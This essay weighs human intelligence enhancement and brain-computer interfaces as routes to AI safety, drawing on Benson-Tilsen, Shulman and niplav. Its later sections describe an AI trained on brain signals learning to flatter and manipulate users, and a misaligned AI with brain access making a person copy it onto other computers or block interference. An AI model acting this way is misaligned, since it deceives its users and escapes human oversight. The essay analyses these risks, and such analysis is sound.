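Benson-Tilsen wants to create many people whose intelligence is 7 standard deviations above average, which would be an IQ of 205. No test can measure an IQ that high, so the number mainly indicates how rare such people would be. By his figures, about one person in a trillion would reach it naturally, so probably nobody alive has. He thinks that making advanced AI safe requires solving philosophical problems that today's population could not solve in the few decades available.

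The LessWrong sequence calls for people who are 3 to 6 standard deviations beyond the most capable people alive today at the kinds of thinking that matter for AI risk. One of them might work out how to define corrigibility mathematically, so that developers could build an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. Another might be persuasive enough to negotiate a pause in AI development. Yudkowsky, who with Soares wants development to stop, hopes enhanced people would use the time to solve alignment, according to Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), where HIA means human intelligence amplification.

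Benson-Tilsen mainly argues that good outcomes usually take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Extra intelligence should therefore help people who want to build safe AI more than it helps people who would build dangerous AI. He thinks this matters most when there is only one chance, as with an AI that could kill everyone and leave nobody to learn from the mistake.

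He also expects smarter AI researchers to see the danger sooner. Developers would find it harder to dismiss a warning to stop if it came from people who were plainly smarter and better informed than they were. And if millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, people would have less reason to gamble on AI. This last argument is the weakest, because companies also build AI to make money and beat their rivals.

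A more general argument is the reversal test. Making everyone less intelligent would probably not make the world safer, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level were exactly the safest. So raising intelligence would probably make the world safer. Benson-Tilsen admits that this is not a proof, and he later raised an objection himself, that today's level may be special because our institutions have adapted to it. Regulators know roughly what today's scientists can do and what they can hide, and might be much worse at supervising people who were far cleverer.

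None of this supports implants in particular. Benson-Tilsen, who prefers genetic changes, dismisses brain-computer interfaces as "weaksauce" in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*.

### Would they arrive in time?

Shulman agreed that enhancement could help with alignment if it were widespread before AI reached human level, but doubted that it would be. Much of the difference between people's abilities arises while the brain is developing, so large gains in adults are difficult. In the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen's 2026 sequel, one participant guessed that $200 million to $1 billion might make strong genetic enhancement technically possible within five to ten years. Even then, the first enhanced children would not be adults until about 2050.

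The plan therefore works only if AI progress is slow or someone slows it down. *New cause area*, a March 2026 post by Benson-Tilsen, accepts that a pause comes first, but argues that people will still need a long-term way out of the danger. He guesses that having enhanced people ready in 40 years instead of 50 would cut the risk of catastrophe by about one percentage point, even if human-level AI is likely within 15 years.

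A simple model shows how such a small figure could arise. Suppose there is an even chance that human-level AI arrives within 15 years, and the risk is the same every year. Then:

chance that it has not arrived after *t* years = 0.5^(*t* ÷ 15)

In this model, enhanced people have about a 10% chance of being ready in time if enhancement takes 50 years and a 16% chance if it takes 40, so a ten-year speedup adds about six percentage points. If they then prevented a catastrophe in one case out of six, the total risk would fall by one point, which is a lot if the catastrophe is human extinction. But even on the faster schedule, enhancement comes too late 84% of the time.

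### Would intelligence be enough?

A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* estimated that between one and eight million people have IQs above 145, and pointed out that almost none of them work on the dangers of AI. The commenter concluded that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with strategic competence, the ability to recognise which problems matter and act on them. Cleverer people might therefore create new strategic problems faster than they solve the old ones.

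The number alone doesn't prove this, because few people of any intelligence change careers to work on a global problem, and some of those millions have considered the danger and think it is exaggerated. Benson-Tilsen, who was still thinking the question through, tentatively answered that strategic competence takes both intelligence and other traits that nobody has identified. More intelligence would greatly help people who already have those traits, but would be a poor substitute for them in anyone else.

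It is also somewhat unclear what enhanced people would add to AI. AI already proves theorems that the best mathematicians could not, and may soon do much of the technical work on alignment. Enhanced people might then be most useful for judging whether the AI had solved the right problem and whether to believe it. They would need to understand its work well enough to catch a misleading argument, which is easier than producing the work but could still be beyond anyone alive today.

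### Choosing people to trust

The plan also relies on enhanced people using their abilities well. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a post in the LessWrong sequence, argues that enhanced people would be a better starting point than an AI because human brains have already produced many kind people, and people can partly observe their own motives. The author would choose candidates with long careers of helping others, strong introspection and good reports from friends and relatives. Enhancing several at once would reduce the danger that one isolated person developed strange aims. The author accepts that everyone else would still be trusting someone to be good.

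One reader thought the most important qualification was a record of keeping promises that required sacrifice and brought no reward. Someone who was generally kind but had made no commitment to existing people might come to care more about new beings they could create. The author agreed but had no principled way to select for such commitment. The plan calls for a group, and the author could name only one person who had shown this commitment, Yudkowsky.

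Enhancement might also change the motives that made someone a good choice. The post describes a patient who found that a deep-brain electrode gave her erotic feelings and pressed its button so often that she neglected everything else. Its author expects most failures to disable the person in this way rather than make them dangerous, but notes that someone who lost empathy for outsiders would still be fully capable of doing harm. A reply to *Biological superintelligence*, a post that called enhanced brains the "holy grail" of AI safety, argued more generally that changing a brain may change the parts that make its owner trustworthy, and that adding a machine to it raises the same problem as using an outside AI.

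### Smarter people may speed up dangerous AI

In January 2026, Benson-Tilsen set out the case against his own plan in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which lists every reason he could think of that enhancement might make a catastrophe more likely. He doesn't believe many of them, but says that some do worry him. He assumes that anyone could get the enhancement, because restricting it to people of good character would be impractical and hard to defend.

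The main worry is that enhanced people would also work on making AI more powerful. Suppose that making AI safe would take *A* years of research at today's speed and building a dangerous AI would take *C* years. If enhancement makes the safety research *x* times as fast and the other research *y* times as fast, safety comes first only if:

*x* ÷ *y* > *A* ÷ *C*

If *A* is 30 years and *C* is 10, enhancement has to speed up safety research more than three times as much as it speeds up the rest of AI research. Doubling the speed of both would bring safe AI in 15 years and dangerous AI in five, so dangerous AI would still come first, and five years sooner than without enhancement.

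There are several reasons to expect *y* to be larger. AI companies offer money and status, and they can test thousands of ideas in parallel on systems that already exist. Safety researchers can't yet experiment on the systems that worry them most, and each has to understand why earlier approaches failed before suggesting a new one. Benson-Tilsen infers that safety research gains mainly from a few extremely clever people, while companies can also make good use of many fairly clever ones. A device that made many people modestly cleverer could therefore be worse for safety than no device.

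A pause would help less than it seems to. Governments can find and regulate big data centres, but a theorist with an ordinary computer is much harder to detect. Benson-Tilsen expects enhancement to speed up theoretical work most, because it depends more on difficult ideas than on money or equipment. A pause long enough for enhanced people to grow up could therefore leave them free to do the research it was least able to stop. Enhancement might speed up regulation very little, because persuading the public and negotiating with other countries take time however clever the negotiators are.

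Enhancement might also make people more capable without making them wiser. Benson-Tilsen compares this to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. One commenter called this the strongest argument against enhancement, because engineers would probably aim for higher IQ scores, and no comparable test of wisdom exists. Niplav similarly thinks interfaces that raised everyone's intelligence but not their wisdom would help dangerous AI research as much as safety research.

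Benson-Tilsen anticipated this in part 1. He argued that if society directs so many clever people into dangerous work, that is itself a central cause of the risk, and fixing it is so hard that it may take more brainpower. He could be right that ordinary people won't manage it, but enhanced people would have to change where society sends its talent before most of them took jobs at AI companies themselves.

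### Brain recordings as an aid to alignment

Using brain-computer interfaces to help align AI is less ambitious because the devices would only need to read the brain. Developers often train AI by asking people which of its responses they prefer. A yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit, and a rating from 1 to 10 at most 3.3 bits. If a device could detect 15 reactions, such as disgust, amusement and approval, and grade each from 1 to 10, one response could yield up to 50 bits. The true figure would be lower because reactions overlap, but the AI would still have more to learn from than a single rating.

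Niplav describes one version in which an AI shows a person possible outcomes, reads how desirable each seems to them, and looks for ways to bring about the best one. In another, a person with an interface follows the AI's reasoning as it happens and spots suspicious steps.

To interpret the recordings, developers would first have to ask people what they were feeling and match the answers to the brain activity, so the results could be only as good as those reports. Reactions also differ from values. Someone trying to give up smoking may react strongly to a cigarette, and an AI that learned from the reaction would buy them cigarettes. Niplav doubts that the brain stores a clear list of ultimate goals that engineers could find and copy.

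A more serious problem, raised by a commenter on *Don't build mindreading*, a post opposing the technology, is that an AI that learns from brain activity may learn to manipulate people, especially if developers reward it for producing a particular brain state. A system rewarded whenever its user's brain showed approval could succeed by giving good advice or by getting better at flattery. Training on user ratings already encourages flattery, and direct access to brain activity would show the AI which flattery was working.

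After weighing the arguments, niplav raised the estimated value of interface research for alignment by a factor of about 1.5, but still preferred other work, such as learning to interpret what happens inside AI systems. That seems reasonable, because developers can still learn a lot by asking people more detailed questions, which is much cheaper than interface research.

### Testing whether leaders keep a treaty

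Countries might agree to stop building dangerous AI but fear that their rivals would continue in secret. In his comment on *We have to Upgrade*, Shulman suggested that interfaces might let the leaders of the United States and China verify that each was telling the truth about such a treaty. This use would not require any enhancement, since the device would only have to show whether someone was lying.

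It would have to do so very reliably. Suppose a device catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest answers, and one in ten of the leaders tested is cheating. Among 1,000 leaders, the device would miss five of the 100 cheats and accuse 45 of the 900 who were honest. A leader who passed would almost certainly be honest, but so would about a third of those who failed. Governments might be reluctant to risk a treaty, or a war, on such a test.

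A leader also has good reason to practise beating a brain-scanning lie detector. Today's speech decoders work with users who want them to succeed and who provide training data. One commenter on *Don't build mindreading* expected devices built for deliberate communication to read only the words the wearer was trying to send, which would make them useless for catching lies. Another doubted that leaders would let anyone scan them, because they know military secrets, and pointed out that a leader who supplied the device could rig it.

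Even a perfect test would reveal only what the leader believes. A president whose generals hid an AI project could truthfully deny its existence. Inspectors would have to test the generals and engineers as well, and would still want to check the data centres. The test would be most useful for detecting theoretical research, which leaves no data centre to inspect.

### Letting an AI into the brain

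All of these uses require software to interpret brain activity, and much of that software will be AI. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026) predicts that reading from and writing to the brain will be among the most transformative uses of AI within the next decade, beginning with patients who can't speak or move. People may therefore give AI access to their brains for good medical reasons long before anyone tries to use that access for safety.

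Shulman warned against giving an untrusted AI such access. He thought a trustworthy one would hardly need it, because it would understand people very well through ordinary speech.

Niplav explains that writing to the brain is risky because people have some defences against manipulation by words, which they have long experienced, but no comparable defence against an opponent that can stimulate their neurons directly. An AI with harmful aims might use this access to make a person copy it onto other computers, or to stop them from interfering with its plans. A device that only reads brain activity would rule out direct control, but the AI could still learn what persuades its user and choose what to show them.

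The danger depends on which AI gets access to the brain. A small decoder that runs on the implant, has no internet connection and only translates signals is much safer than a general agent that can plan. Enhancement makes it harder to stick to such a limited system. In the LessWrong proposal for simulated neurons, the AI would take part in the user's thinking, and its designers would want it to be as capable as possible. The people relied on to judge whether AI is safe would then be using an AI for part of that judgment.

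### A tool for dictators

Reading minds could also help a government control its people. Niplav cites Jack (2020) for the argument that interfaces could contribute to a stable worldwide totalitarian regime. A dictatorship that could read thoughts would know who is secretly disloyal, which most dictatorships have to guess. One that could write to the brain might punish or prevent disloyal thoughts.

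*Don't build mindreading* argues that mindreading technology favours "those who rule without consent", because people who enjoy working together gain little from detecting traitors, while a dictator's survival may depend on it. In the post's example, a reliable lie detector would have exposed Oskar Schindler, who saved more than 1,000 Jews during the Holocaust by repeatedly lying to Nazi officials.

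Revolts depend on people discovering that others share their doubts. Suppose a regime orders ten officers to fire on a crowd. The first will refuse whatever the others do, the second will refuse if one other officer has, the third if two have, and so on. One refusal leads to the next until all ten have refused. But if the regime detects the first officer's doubts with a scan and replaces him with a loyalist, nobody refuses, even though the other nine feel the same as before.

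Some readers of the post thought mind-reading could protect the public instead, by testing whether candidates for powerful jobs had good intentions. One argued that the technology wouldn't make modern dictatorships much worse, because they could already prevent revolts by disrupting communication. Another replied that we already catch powerful people lying and often do nothing about it. As a third commenter said, the effect would depend on who held power when the devices appeared. For example, a parliament might require ministers to take the test, while a dictator would impose it on everyone else.

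Today's best implants could not do this, because they require brain surgery and a cooperative user. A headset would be more useful to a police state. The start-up Conduit is collecting brain data without surgery from people who come to its San Francisco office to talk to an AI, and hopes to develop what it calls telepathy. In *No, we should not develop telepathy*, Decker doubts that it will work, because thoughts and brain recordings are both so noisy. He thinks that if it did work, it would be the greatest help to totalitarianism ever invented.

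### Who gets the device, and who controls it?

Supporters of enhancement disagree about who should have it. The LessWrong post proposes starting with a few carefully chosen people. Benson-Tilsen wants it to be widely available, because a small group with exclusive access could escape everyone else's control. If everyone became more capable, they could still restrain the most reckless among them. Choosing a few people allows some check on their character but concentrates power. Wide access avoids that concentration, but it would also enhance people who will use it to build dangerous AI.

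Even if enhancement were open to everyone, some people would get it first. *HIA and X-risk part 2* warns that they might be unusually reckless, since cautious people would wait. They might also form a close community that shared the same mistakes, and the public might trust them too much because they were so clever. Other people might stop trying to influence the future because they no longer believed they could.

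People could also lose the choice of whether to be enhanced. Lawyers who need implants to keep their clients can at least change careers, but a soldier who refuses an order to get one may go to prison. An army that believed a rival's officers had implants would have a strong reason to require them. Benson-Tilsen adds that governments willing to force enhancement on people might then force them to work on AI, and that a country left behind in enhancement might rush to build AI to catch up. Employers may be more interested in reading minds than in enhancing them. *Don't build mindreading* predicts that large corporations will use the technology to work out which employees are thinking of leaving.

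People with implants will also depend on the companies that make them. The software access that let Neuralink's engineers restore Noland Arbaugh's cursor control would also let a company reduce an ability, charge more for it or end support. Both Neuralink and Merge Labs have close ties to AI developers. If enhanced people negotiated a pause in AI development, they might be using implants made by the companies they wanted to restrain.

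Laws on neural data deal with only part of this. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information from it. In 2024 Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information that their privacy laws cover, which gives people some say over how companies use it. Both state laws regulate businesses rather than the police or the army, and Colorado's does not protect people as employees. A right to keep brain data private also doesn't oblige a company to keep an implant working.

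### Would greater ability mean higher moral status?

Agar feared that radically enhanced people might matter more morally than everyone else. The plan to create people who can solve alignment would produce the kind of radically enhanced people he was worried about.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan replied to this kind of worry in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He treats being a person as a threshold. Anyone who can act for reasons and answer to others for what they do has full moral status, and being better at these things doesn't raise it. We don't think a brilliant judge's life is worth more than an average plumber's, and on this view, giving the judge an implant wouldn't change that.

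Jeff McMahan, in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), took the possibility of a higher status more seriously. Many people justify treating humans better than animals by our greater mental abilities. If those abilities raise our status above a dog's, someone has to explain why a similar leap beyond us would not raise it again, and why the highest threshold would lie just below the abilities of ordinary adults, where it is convenient for us.

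Buchanan's view fits better with how we treat one another, but equal status doesn't guarantee an equal say. Courts already let guardians manage the money of adults who can't understand a contract, and they don't regard those adults' lives as less valuable. If enhanced people wrote contracts that only they could follow, they might sincerely conclude that everyone else needed a guardian.
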